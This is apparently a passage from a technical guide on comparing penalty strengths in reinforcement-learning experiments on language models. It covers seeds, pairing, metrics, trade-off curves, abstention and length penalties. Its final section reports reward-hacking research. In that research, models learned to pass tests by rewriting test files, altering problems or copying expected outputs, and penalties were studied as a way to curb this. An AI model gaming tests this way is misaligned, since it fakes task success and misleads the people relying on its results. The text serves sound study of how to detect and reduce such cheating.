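The advice on seed counts grew out of research on games and simulated robots, where a run might take minutes or hours. In 2018, Colas and colleagues cited a recent review in which every paper had used five seeds or fewer. Such small counts were still common four years later. At a major 2022 conference, 18 papers used a popular set of simulated robots. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) found in *AdaStop* that 11 of these papers had used three to five runs and only 3 had used more than ten.

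Meanwhile, the recommended number of runs rose. Patterson and colleagues concluded that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim, and that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed. In *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable confidence intervals are. They ran eight algorithms on fourteen environments, about 334,000 times for each combination, to get nearly exact averages. They then drew small samples from these runs and checked how often a 95% interval contained the right answer. When every environment counted equally, it took about 100 seeds per combination for the intervals to contain the right answer 95% of the time. They concluded that rigorous rankings of algorithms often require too much computation to be practical, and that researchers should also run narrower experiments on how an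 algorithm works.

In current practice, the number of repeats depends mostly on how much compute each run takes. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, used 50 paired seeds for each of five methods on two small simulated tasks, enough to report a convincing absence of difference. On one task their method finished 0.1 points below a rival method that was given the task's hidden rule, with a 95% interval from 0.3 below to 0.1 above, on a scale where both scored about 84. With three runs per arm, a common number in recent work on language models, "no significant difference" usually means only that the experiment was too small.

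### Pairing runs by seed

One way to get more from each run is to use the same seeds in both arms and analyse the difference within each pair. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, sets out the statistics. If runs with the same seed have correlated scores, with correlation ρ, and both arms have the same σ, the variance of the average difference over n pairs is

2σ² (1 − ρ) / n

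When the correlation between paired runs is ρ = 0.75, pairing cuts the variance to a quarter. The experiment that needed 29 runs per arm now needs 7 pairs, or about 9 after the small-sample correction. At ρ = 0.5 it needs about 16 pairs. If the correlation is negative, pairing increases the variance.

Sharma compared learned tax policies that could pay a basic income with ones that could not, using 22 seeds in an economic simulator, and measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between runs sharing a seed. For the effect on wealth inequality, the paired interval was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as unpaired widened it to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. Sharma's explanation is that the seed largely determined which of a few broad tax regimes the learner settled into, and the basic income made only local adjustments.

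Long runs of a language model may not stay aligned in this way. Two arms with the same seed begin with the same model and prompts, but after the first update their probabilities differ slightly. The same random numbers can then select different words, and one different word can change the rest of an answer, so the next update uses different answers. If the whole program shares one random-number generator, answers of different lengths also use different numbers of random draws, so the order of later prompts may also differ between the arms. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate generators for the learner and the environment. For a language model, that means one for the prompts and another for sampling answers, so that at least the prompts stay matched.

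Across three pairs of runs, the gains varied less than independent runs would suggest in one recent experiment and more in another. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a new training method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation of these gains was 0.17, compared with about 0.76 expected from independent runs with the same spread within each arm. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), the gains were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. Their standard deviation was 0.61, larger than that of either arm (0.32 and 0.34), which implies a correlation of about −0.7 between the arms. The published paired interval for the average gain is 1.64 to 4.65 points, whereas an unpaired analysis of the same six runs would have given roughly 2.4 to 3.9.

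Three pairs are far too few to estimate a correlation, so neither case shows what to expect elsewhere. With so few pairs, a paired analysis also tends to give a wider interval when ρ is zero. Its 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 2.78 for two independent groups of three. Sharing seeds between arms takes no extra work, but the experimenter should decide whether to analyse the runs as pairs or as independent groups before she sees which gives the narrower interval.

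### Outcomes that happen to a whole run

Some outcomes are binary, such as whether a run collapses or whether a policy discovers how to rewrite the test file. If a fraction p of runs fail, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For three runs, that probability stays above 5% until p reaches 63%, so an arm with no failures in three runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Ruling out a rate of 10% by the same 5% threshold takes 29 runs without a failure, and even 50 such runs are compatible with a rate of about 6%.

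Rare failures are easy to miss with only a few runs. Patterson and colleagues describe a learning algorithm that did very badly in about 5% of runs on a simple navigation task. An experimenter using ten runs would miss this failure about 60% of the time, and would then overestimate the average performance and underestimate the spread. They also warn against the popular practice of reducing noise by discarding the best and worst quarters of the runs, because this can remove the failures that matter.

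Comparing failure rates between arms takes still more runs. If all three runs at one λ collapse and none of the three at another do, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.10. With four runs per arm and the same all-or-none split, p = 0.03. Distinguishing a failure rate of 5% from one of 25% with 80% power takes nearly 50 runs per arm.

An average can hide such a split. One method that Corazza and colleagues tested had to visit certain sites in the right order to cure a simulated patient. It completed the sequence in 42.2% of all test episodes. But half the runs did so in most of their episodes, while 16 of the 50 did so in at most about 15%. The share of runs above a threshold set in advance is often more informative than the mean, and plotting every run as a dot is easy.

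### What to hold fixed

The arms should share everything that the coefficient does not change: the starting checkpoint, the pool of training prompts, the algorithm and its normalisation, the number of answers per prompt, the test and the stopping rule. *MLToolBench* (2026), which tests agents that build machine-learning systems, is a good example. Each run started from the same checkpoint, used 80 training tasks and lasted 100 updates. The researchers scored each run's final checkpoint with the same evaluation seeds, and did not choose a seed or checkpoint by its test result.

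The stopping rule needs particular care when policies are unstable. In the experiment by Corazza and colleagues, 39 of one neural-network method's 50 runs fell from at least 90% success to 20% or less at some point during the last 20 of 501 checkpoints. A researcher free to choose the checkpoint could have reported a high or a low success rate for most runs. Corazza and colleagues smoothed each run's curve and used its last point. Fixing the final step, or averaging a set number of late checkpoints, works equally well if the rule is the same in every arm.

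Software can change during an experiment. *What Broke & Why* describes a result that would not reproduce because a library update, not the seed, had altered it. If all the λ = 0 runs finish before the λ = 0.5 runs begin, an update between them looks exactly like an effect of the penalty. The experimenter should freeze software versions, run the arms side by side and assign runs to machines at random. Random assignment here guards against differences between machines and dates, rather than between people as in a test on users.

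### Equal steps, equal compute or equal KL divergence

Holding the number of training steps fixed lets us compare the policies that each coefficient produces after that much training. The result can depend on the number chosen. *What Broke & Why* compared methods for stabilising training and found that COMBO had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, while GSPO reached the highest training reward over the full budget of 100 steps. These results differ in measure as well as training length, and COMBO's later validation results were missing, so they don't establish which method is better overall.

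Arms trained for the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute. A length penalty shortens answers, which reduces the compute each step needs, so an arm with a heavy penalty could take more steps within the same compute budget. An experimenter with a fixed budget might reasonably match the arms on computing time rather than steps.

Matching on KL divergence measures whether the penalty improves the true score for a given amount of movement away from the reference policy. A heavier penalty often slows that movement, so the result can differ from a comparison at equal steps. Suppose that after 1,000 steps the λ = 0 arm has reached a divergence of 40 and a true score of 62%, while the λ = 0.5 arm has reached 15 and 58%. At equal steps, the penalised arm scores 4 percentage points lower. Now suppose the λ = 0 arm also had a true score of 58% when it passed through a divergence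 of 15 at step 300. The arms are then level at equal divergence, which suggests that the penalty did little more than slow training down. If the unpenalised arm had scored only 54% at that point, the penalty would have produced a higher true score for the same amount of movement.

To compare runs at equal divergence, the experimenter saves checkpoints often and plots each run's true score against its divergence, measured on the same prompts with the same estimator. She should treat the result as an explanation, not as the main effect, because λ changes the divergence and matching on it removes part of λ's effect. Some arms may never reach the same divergence. A length penalty can also lower an answer's divergence just by making the answer shorter, since divergence is summed over tokens.

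### Should each arm have its own learning rate?

The *learning rate* sets how far each update moves the policy's parameters. Without group normalisation, a heavier penalty can enlarge the updates as well as redirect them, and a smaller learning rate might undo some of the damage. Using the same learning rate in every arm measures the effect of changing only λ in an existing system, which is what a team about to make that change wants to know. It doesn't measure how well each λ could work with a learning rate tuned for it. A team has usually tuned its learning rate at its current λ, which gives that arm an advantage.

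Patterson and colleagues show how large this advantage can be. On a simulated moon-landing task, a well-known algorithm with settings borrowed from another task looked much worse than a new one, but improved greatly after retuning. They recommend trying the same number of settings for every algorithm. In a penalty test, the experimenter could try the same three learning rates in each arm and choose one per arm by a rule fixed in advance. The experimenter would then train the chosen settings again with new seeds, because luck contributed to the winning setting's first score.

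To save compute, experimenters can keep one learning rate for the main experiment and repeat only the two most important arms at half and double that rate. If the order of the arms reverses, the conclusion about λ holds only at the original learning rate.

### Looking before the end

Checking the results after every few runs and stopping once the difference is significant can save compute, but it raises the false-positive rate because each check is another chance for noise to produce a significant difference. With five equally spaced checks, each tested at 5%, the overall false-positive rate is about 14%.

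The remedy is to plan in advance when to check the results and to require stronger evidence at each check. The simplest version divides the 5% significance level equally, so that five checks use 1% each. AdaStop, the method of Mathieu and colleagues, is more efficient. In their illustration, two agents are run in batches of five each, and the test stops after the third batch, when it finds a difference. The experimenter also sets a maximum number of runs in advance. When Mathieu and colleagues compared standard algorithms with a maximum of 30 runs each, one pair needed only five runs per algorithm on one robot task, but used all 30 on another without showing a difference. For small samples, AdaStop's guarantee concerns whether the two sets of scores have the same distribution, not whether their means are equal. The test could therefore find a difference even if a penalty only made training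 less reliable.

Stopping individual runs early can bias the comparison between penalty strengths. If an engineer stops any run whose reward lags, she will stop more runs in the arms with heavier penalties, because subtracting a penalty lowers the reward even when the policy is just as good. Collapsed runs should stay in the results. A run lost to a hardware fault can be repeated with the same seed, provided the fault was unrelated to the policy's behaviour.

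### Two penalties at once

Many systems have more than one penalty. If an experiment changes them together, as Mohamadi and colleagues did, their effects cannot be separated. A *factorial design* tests every combination of penalty settings. For example, if a length penalty and a cheating penalty can each be on or off, there are four combinations, and each receives a quarter of the runs.

Every run then helps estimate the effects of both penalties. The average effect of the length penalty is the mean of all runs with it minus the mean of all runs without it, and the average effect of the cheating penalty is calculated the same way from the same runs. With σ = 4, about 60 runs, 15 per combination, are enough to detect an average effect of 3 points from each penalty. Two separate experiments would need nearly twice as many.

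The design can also reveal an *interaction*, in which the effect of one penalty depends on the other. Interactions are likely when GRPO adds up rewards and penalties before normalising, because each penalty then changes the other's effective weight. If the length penalty lowers accuracy by 1 point without the cheating penalty and by 7 points with it, the average effect of 4 points is inaccurate for both systems.

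An interaction is a difference between two differences, so detecting one takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size. Detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 230 runs here. A smaller factorial experiment can detect only large interactions, and an experimenter who can't run that many should at least test the combination of penalties she intends to use.

### When only one or two runs are affordable

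Suppose the true difference is 3 points, σ is 4 and each arm gets one run. The worse arm will score higher about 30% of the time, or about 23% of the time with two runs per arm. Choosing the higher-scoring arm is still better than tossing a coin, and may be sensible if the team can easily reverse the decision, but the result is very weak evidence about λ.

The best use of one extra run is often to repeat the control, which *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* advises doing before testing any changes. If two control runs differ by 5 points, noise alone could explain a 4-point gap between arms. Close agreement between the controls is less informative and doesn't prove that the noise is small. With σ = 4, two identical arms land within 2 points of each other more than a quarter of the time.

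*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows why one seed may not be enough. It compares a variant of GRPO with the original on competition mathematics. In the main experiment, the variant's first-attempt accuracy was 1.0 point higher than the original's. With two other seeds, it was 0.1 and 0.5 points lower. When each problem allowed 256 attempts, the variant led with all three seeds, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. One run would have been enough to show the direction of the difference with 256 attempts, but it would have been misleading for first-attempt accuracy.

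*What Broke & Why* accepts a single seed for some measurements of a finished system, such as its speed, when many repeated measurements show that the number is stable. It requires more than one seed for a gain of 2 points from reinforcement learning, because variation between seeds is the main uncertainty there. The author withdrew an earlier claim, based on one seed, that a compressed number format caused no loss of quality when it failed to meet the book's own standard for seeds.

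A team with a small budget can also ask a narrower question, as Jordan and colleagues suggest. One run can show whether the update gives detected cheats positive advantages in that run, and the algebra of normalisation can explain why. The team can also estimate the effect of λ and its spread from many runs of a smaller model, then use a single run of the large model to check for major disagreement. Results from the smaller model may not carry over, however, just as the normalisation that helped at 1.5 billion parameters made no detectable difference at 7 billion. Another option is to do single runs at several values of λ, because neighbouring values partly repeat one another if the effect is smooth. But if the penalty has a threshold, a real jump between two neighbouring values looks the same as one unlucky seed, and only another run at each value can distinguish them.

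## Which metrics compare penalty strengths fairly?

The most common error in comparing penalty strengths is to rank the arms by their own training reward. This reward is R − λC, and λ differs between the arms, so each arm's reward weights C differently. Training software plots the training reward for every run, so it is the first number an experimenter sees.

Suppose an experimenter trains a model to answer questions, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Arm A, trained at λ = 0.5, is right on 70% of questions and wrong on 25%. Arm B, trained at λ = 2, is right on 62% and wrong on 6%.

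| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored at λ = 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.59 |
| Scored at λ = 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A scores higher than B, 0.575 to 0.50, when each arm is scored by its own reward. But B scores higher in both rows of the table, where both arms are scored with the same λ.

When each arm is scored with its own λ, a heavier penalty can never score higher than a lighter one under ideal training. If the best possible policy at λ = 2 is rescored at λ = 0.5, its score can't fall, because each wrong answer loses fewer points. The best policy at λ = 0.5 scores at least as high as that. The best achievable reward therefore stays level or falls as λ rises, however much the penalty improves the answers. Apart from noise and imperfect training, ranking arms this way favours the smallest λ before the experiment begins.

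The table also shows a fault in arm A's training. A was trained at λ = 0.5 but scores worse than B at that value, which would not happen if A's training had been ideal.

Which arm wins depends on λ. A scores 0.70 − 0.25λ and B scores 0.62 − 0.06λ, so A leads until λ reaches 0.08/0.19, or about 0.42, and B leads after that. Naming a single winner therefore requires choosing λ, the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels. The choice should depend on the intended use, since an error in a quiz does less harm than one in a prescription. The experimenter should fix λ before seeing the results and apply it to every arm. If the people involved can't agree on a value, she can report the range of λ over which each arm leads.

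Mohamadi and colleagues scored each of their logic-puzzle models at every error penalty λ in their sweep. The model trained at λ = 0 scored 0.837 when evaluated at λ = 0 and −2.36 at λ = 20. The model trained at λ = 10 scored 0.559 at λ = 20, higher than the model trained at λ = 20, which had learned to abstain on everything and so scored 0 at any λ.

A repeat of the experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and harder mathematics problems. Readers can work out where each of three arms leads the other two from the reported figures.

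| Trained at | Right | Wrong | No answer | Leads when the evaluation λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | below 0.19 |
| λ = 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.19 to 7.1 |
| λ = 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | above 7.1 |

Each arm outscores the other two at the λ it trained on, as expected. When λ is above about 23, a model that never answered would outscore all three. Mohamadi and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its reward on these same problems, so the figures probably overstate performance a little.

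### The abstention threshold

Under this scoring, He and colleagues worked out that an ideally trained model answers only when q, its chance of being right, exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is one third for arm A and two thirds for arm B. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trace the choice between answering and abstaining to a rule that Chow published in 1970.

The threshold explains the crossing at 0.42. Per 100 questions, B gives 8 fewer right answers than A and 19 fewer wrong ones. If the only difference is that B withholds 27 answers that A would give, 30% of those answers are right. That is below A's own threshold of one third, so A should have withheld them too. Two arms tie when λ equals the number of right answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided, which here is 8/19, or 0.42.

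Thresholds also put differently written rewards on one scale. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer fixes the threshold at one half, which is the case λ = 1. Other designers keep the −1 for a wrong answer but give abstaining a variable reward *a*. Answering then has the higher expected reward when q > (1 + *a*)/2, which Mohamadi and colleagues convert to λ = (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*). They calculate that Jha and colleagues' sweep of *a* from −0.95 to 0.3 covers λ from 0.03 to 1.86. *TIAR* proposes an abstention reward that changes with the policy's success rate on each question, from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. Under that scheme, the training reward isn't comparable even between early and late steps of one run.

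Real training can reach the ideal threshold indirectly or not at all. In Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 10 run, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300, so anyone who had stopped at step 80 would have recorded a collapse. The λ = 20 run did collapse. Collapse is hard to reverse because when every answer in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are all equal and produce no update. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its theory of such collapses as a "dynamical caveat" to scoring schemes that penalise errors, and notes that several other groups had encountered an "abstention trap" in practice.

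The final coefficient may not determine the result. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, the model can bluff with a verdict that is rewarded without being checked, or give the honest verdict with evidence that a program checks. Models trained from the start at one ratio between the two rewards fell to 4–15% honest verdicts, and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps. When the same starting model first trained with a higher reward for honesty and then switched to that ratio, its share of honest verdicts stayed at or above 67% with all three seeds.

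### What to report for each arm

Logging the components of the reward separately fixes the own-reward problem. The average reward and average penalty for each arm are enough to compute its score at any λ, as in the tables above, but they can't be recovered from R − λC alone. If there are several penalties, each needs to be logged separately. Mohamadi and colleagues also penalised bad formatting, so a full record of their arms includes the shares of responses that were right, wrong, abstentions and malformed.

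An A/B test report should give the true score first, measured on the same held-out prompts in every arm. It should also give the rate of the penalised behaviour in natural units, such as the percentage of answers that cheat or the number of tokens per answer. The weighted penalty λC can't replace this rate, because it can rise with λ even if the behaviour becomes rarer. If a detector measures the rate, its errors may differ between arms.

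KL divergence from the reference policy is the penalised quantity in a sweep of β. In any other sweep, it helps to distinguish an arm that learned something different from one that hardly changed. If answer length differs between arms, the experimenter should report KL divergence per token as well as per answer.

The last group is guardrail metrics, the web experimenters' term for measures that should not get worse. Bottman and Oblomkov's work on program checking shows why they are needed. Their models read a Python function and answer either "correct" or "buggy", and with "buggy" they must give an input on which the function supposedly fails. A program verifies that input, but nothing verifies the answer "correct". The main measure was the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy. A model that called every program buggy would score 100%, so Bottman and Oblomkov also tracked the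 share of correct programs that the model called correct. When the average reward for an attempted counterexample was twice the reward for answering "correct", that share was about the same after 100 steps as before training. When it was three times the reward, the share fell to 45% in one model and 52% in the other.

Every guardrail needs a tolerance set in advance, such as a loss of at most 1 point. An arm passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is within that tolerance.

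### Trade-off curves

The experimenter can use these numbers to plot each arm as a point, with the true score on one axis and the rate of penalised behaviour on the other. The line through the arms is a *trade-off curve*. A setting is *dominated* if another is at least as good on both axes and better on one. A dominated setting can't be the best at any positive exchange rate between the two measures, so she can discard it without agreeing on an exchange rate.

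In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a bonus α for words that seemed important and a penalty λ for the rest of an over-long answer. With α and λ both at 0.05, the model was 36.1% accurate and used 2,291 tokens per answer. Raising λ to 0.08 gave 36.3% and 1,806 tokens. Raising α to 0.07 as well gave 39.9% and 2,179 tokens. The second and third settings both dominate the first, since they scored higher with fewer tokens. Neither dominates the other, because the third was more accurate but used more tokens than the second. The second setting's 0.2-point lead over the first is too small to mean anything, so its advantage over the first is that it uses fewer tokens.

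Trade-off curves usually show diminishing returns. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (2016) proves that, with two possible labels, the lowest achievable error rate falls more and more slowly as the permitted share of abstentions grows, and that the curve's slope at each point is minus half the multiplier on abstention. The mathematics results show the same pattern. Raising λ from 0 to 1 added about 6 points of abstention and removed 5.15 points of error, while raising it to 10 added another 28 points of abstention and removed only 3.5 more points of error.

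Any intermediate penalty strength can be compared with a random mixture of the models trained at the neighbouring strengths, which needs no extra training. An intermediate model that only matches the mixture adds nothing. If the λ = 10 model answered a random 18% of the questions and the λ = 0 model answered the rest, they would abstain on about 6% and get 9.9% wrong. The λ = 1 model abstains about as often but gets only 6.25% wrong, so it is worth training.

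If one model could trace the whole curve, it would save a great deal of compute. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single mathematics model with λ drawn at random for each problem and stated in the prompt. Changing the stated λ moved its abstention rate by only 8 points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. They also trained a model to state its confidence, so they could set the threshold afterwards. This model matched the separately trained ones when errors carried no penalty but did worse when errors were penalized.

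### Moving along the curve, or moving the curve

Suppose an established length penalty gives 80% accuracy at 4,000 tokens per answer, and a new method gives 78% at 2,000. The new method is worse if the old one, with a heavier penalty, would have reached 79% at 2,000 tokens, but better if the old one would have reached only 74%. Testing one setting per method can't distinguish these cases. Even if the new method had given shorter and more accurate answers, the old one might match it at another setting. Each method needs its own sweep of penalty strengths so that accuracy can be compared at equal length.

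In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) varied both the penalty and the training recipe. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 40,000 competition mathematics problems with a very blunt penalty that gave no reward to any answer over 4,000 tokens. Under ordinary GRPO, answers became shorter but accuracy on AIME-24, a set of 30 competition problems, kept falling. Normalising rewards across the whole batch raised accuracy by about 3 points at a similar length. They recovered the remaining loss by allowing larger increases in the probability of unlikely words and by skipping prompts on which every answer earned the same reward.

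They then kept this recipe and tried other length penalties. Changing the penalty traded accuracy against length, and no penalty gave both shorter answers and higher accuracy than the rest. The new recipe improved this trade-off, since on all three tests every point on the best accuracy-length curve came from a model trained with it.

With the blunt penalty, the trained model scored 55.6% on AIME-24 using 3,230 tokens per answer, compared with 55.4% and 13,241 tokens for the starting model. When Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) retested the published model in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, it scored 49.5%, below the starting model's 52.4%. AIME-24 has only 30 problems, so random variation in the sampled answers could explain the whole disagreement. In the same paper, the trained model lost 3.8 points on the 2025 competition and gained 1.6 and 1.1 points on two easier test sets.

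The choice of control matters more than this disagreement. Both comparisons use the starting model as the control, but reinforcement learning without a length penalty usually raises accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained the same starting model with plain GRPO, it reached 57.1% on AIME-24. A penalised model that only gets back to its starting accuracy may therefore be several points below what it would have reached without the penalty. Comparing it with a λ = 0 arm, trained in the same way for the same time, shows how much accuracy the penalty removes.

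### What sweeps of length penalties have found

Li and colleagues first tried the standard penalty, subtracting λ times a measure of length from the task reward. They plotted the task reward separately, and it fell at every λ they tried while the answers rapidly shortened. Group normalisation helps explain why no value worked. When every answer to a prompt fails, λ cancels, so the update favours shorter failed answers just as strongly whatever the penalty strength.

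Their alternative multiplies the task reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length)

where the average runs over the answers to the same prompt. A wrong answer then earns 0 however short it is. At α = 0.33, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 60.1% on AIME-24 with 7,923 tokens, which dominates the 57.1% and 11,079 tokens of plain GRPO. It does not dominate the DLER model, whose answers were less than half as long. In a sweep on a smaller model, α = 1 shortened answers a great deal but left little gain in accuracy. Accuracy improved as α fell towards 0.33. Below that, answers went on getting longer without a consistent gain.

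Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ExpThink* what can happen when the penalty is harsh. Their method records the shortest right answer found so far for each problem. A right answer up to 10% longer than that earns 1, a longer right answer earns reduced credit, and a wrong answer earns 0. The less credit a longer right answer earns, the heavier the penalty. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at four penalty strengths and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500 and the much harder AIME24.

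| Credit for a long right answer | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME24 accuracy | AIME24 tokens | Accuracy per 1,000 tokens, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 61.4 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 43.1 |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 23.3 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 14.7 |
| Starting model | 81.0% | 4,636 | 27.9% | 12,019 | 7.2 |

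Accuracy collapsed in the arm that gave no credit for long right answers. A long right answer earned no more than a wrong one, so the model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong. Yet this arm has by far the best accuracy per token, because its answer length fell by a larger proportion than its accuracy. A model that guessed in one token and was right 1% of the time would score 1,000 on this measure. The collapsed arm isn't dominated either, since no other arm has shorter answers. Bian and colleagues chose a credit of 0.5, so they too gave accuracy more weight than their ratio does.

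Any score that combines accuracy and length weights one against the other. In accuracy per token, halving the length raises the score as much as doubling the accuracy. *Think Dense, Not Long* uses the proportion of tokens saved, plus three times any proportional gain in accuracy or minus five times any proportional loss. By this score, GRPO with a simple length penalty beats reinforcement learning without one by 0.25 to 0.23, although its average accuracy is 3.5 points lower. If gains were multiplied by four instead of three, the order would reverse. A combined score is acceptable if the experimenter states the weights in advance and also reports accuracy and length separately.

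Averaging over tests can hide a penalty that helps on some problems and hurts on others. *Think Dense, Not Long* tests its length penalty at coefficients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Raising the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3 raised accuracy on MATH500 to 86.5%. On the harder AIME25, accuracy fell with every increase, from 24.9% to 23.1%, but this drop is only about 9 answers out of 480 and could be due to chance. The proposed explanation is that the penalty removes padding from easy solutions but necessary steps from hard ones. A separate comparison gives this somewhat better support. When the method no longer reduced the penalty on difficult problems, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 21.9% on AIME25 but hardly changed on MATH500.

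A penalty can also lower accuracy on easier problems while leaving it almost unchanged on harder ones. Li and colleagues tested a penalty that measures how many standard deviations an answer's length lies from the average for its prompt. At λ = 0.2, it left AIME24 accuracy at 41.3%, close to plain GRPO's 41.0%, but cut MATH500 accuracy from 87.2% to 60.5%. Even λ = 0.01 cut MATH500 accuracy to 76.0%. They explain that a policy's answers to an easy problem are all about the same length, so the standard deviation is tiny and a few extra words incur a large penalty. An experimenter who had tested only on the harder AIME24 problems would have concluded that the penalty did not reduce accuracy. Experimenters should therefore report results separately for easy and hard problems, with the difficulty levels fixed before training.

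The length limit during testing can also favour one arm. Zeng and colleagues stopped their own models' answers at 8,192 tokens. Their 8-billion-parameter starting model averaged 7,737 tokens on AIME problems, so many of its answers must have been cut off and counted as wrong. Training with a length penalty raised its average accuracy over four tests from 61.9% to 68.3%. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gain may come from finishing within the limit, which helps users with the same limit but isn't better reasoning. Reporting the share of unfinished answers in each arm, or testing again with a much higher limit, would separate the two effects.

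### Cheating per attempt or per passing answer?

A rate also depends on its denominator. Suppose two arms each attempt the same 100 programming tasks. Under a light penalty, 60 attempts pass the tests, 12 of them by cheating. Under a heavy penalty, 30 pass, 9 of them by cheating. With the heavier penalty, cheating falls from 12% to 9% of attempts but rises from 20% to 30% of passing answers.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The rate of cheating per attempt measures how λ affects how often the model cheats, and the comparison is fair because both arms use the same 100 tasks. λ also affects the number of passing answers, so the rate per passing answer can rise just because honest passes became rarer. Here they fell from 48 to 21. The second rate still matters to someone who accepts every program that passes, since under the heavy penalty 30% of the programs they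 accept are cheats. Publishing the counts of attempts, passes and cheats lets readers compute either rate.

The same choice arises with abstention. Arm A is right on 70 of the 95 questions it answers (74%), and arm B on 62 of 68 (91%). B is more reliable when it answers, but it may be no better at the subject, since it can skip the questions it finds hard. In Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles, the models trained with a penalty abstained on 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. On their mathematics problems, accuracy among answered questions rose from 88.6% at λ = 0 to 95.8% at λ = 10, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 88.6% to 62.9%. Accuracy among answered questions is undefined for an arm that always abstains, because it answers none.

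Average length also depends on which answers are counted. On AIME-24, Liu and colleagues counted the reasoning steps in each answer before and after training. The average fell from 461 steps to 118 over all answers, a cut of 74%, but from 245 to 108 over right answers alone, a cut of 56%. The cut is larger over all answers because the starting model's wrong answers were much longer than its right ones, averaging 736 steps. Comparing lengths only on problems that both arms solve would come closer to measuring how much shorter successful solutions have become.

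## What have experiments found when the true score was known?

Suppose a heavier penalty lowers a model's pass rate from 90% to 70%. The model may have stopped cheating on a fifth of the problems, or it may have become worse at solving them, and we can't tell which from the pass rate alone. To separate the two, researchers build *testbeds*, small training environments with a deliberate loophole. A model can earn the reward by cheating, but the researchers can easily compute, in the best cases exactly, whether it really solved each problem. They normally keep this true score out of the reward and use it only to observe the effects of training.

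### Penalties with a perfect detector

In an arithmetic game used by Khalifa and colleagues, a model can pass by solving the problem, changing the problem or rewriting the test, but only solving the problem counts toward the true score. Of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only two learned to cheat unaided during reinforcement learning, and the other six got better at the game.

Cheating became much more common after *supervised fine-tuning*, a preparatory step in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. OpenAI's model o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned to imitate these solutions and then went through reinforcement learning. It then cheated on 96% of problems when it gave its most probable answer, and on 85% when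 it sampled answers at random. Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly cheated after the same preparation.

Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties only on Qwen2.5-7B, the model most prone to cheating. Cheating fell below 20% with λ at 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, and heavier penalties suppressed it more. The true score recovered and kept improving throughout training. A written instruction not to touch the test cut cheating faster, but the true score then settled near 40%, and stricter wording drove it to zero. The instructions would have looked better than the penalties if only the cheating rate had been measured.

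Khalifa and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used, so each curve may come from a single run. They also smoothed at least some of their curves, which can hide brief jumps. All three penalised arms stayed below 20%, which is unlikely to be luck, but the ranking of the three penalties is much less certain.

The penalty in these arms also used a perfect detector. The penalty applied whenever the proxy score was 1 and the true score was 0, so the true score influenced training, and at λ = 1 the reward would have been the true score. Khalifa and colleagues point out that an engineer could detect cheating without the true score. A model can cheat in this game only by editing a file, and a program that compares the files before and after will catch every edit.

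The penalty also reduced cheating on two programming benchmarks that were not part of the training, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. Cheating there took forms that the penalty had never applied to, such as copying the expected outputs of the visible tests into the program. Among answers that passed the visible tests, the share of cheats on HumanEval fell from 0.38 without a penalty to 0.15 as the penalty increased. On LeetCodeDataset it fell from 0.14 to 0.03. The original model's rate on HumanEval was 0.03, so the penalty did not fully reverse the increase in cheating that came with training. These figures are less exact than those from the game because a language model labelled the cheats. Its agreement with human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

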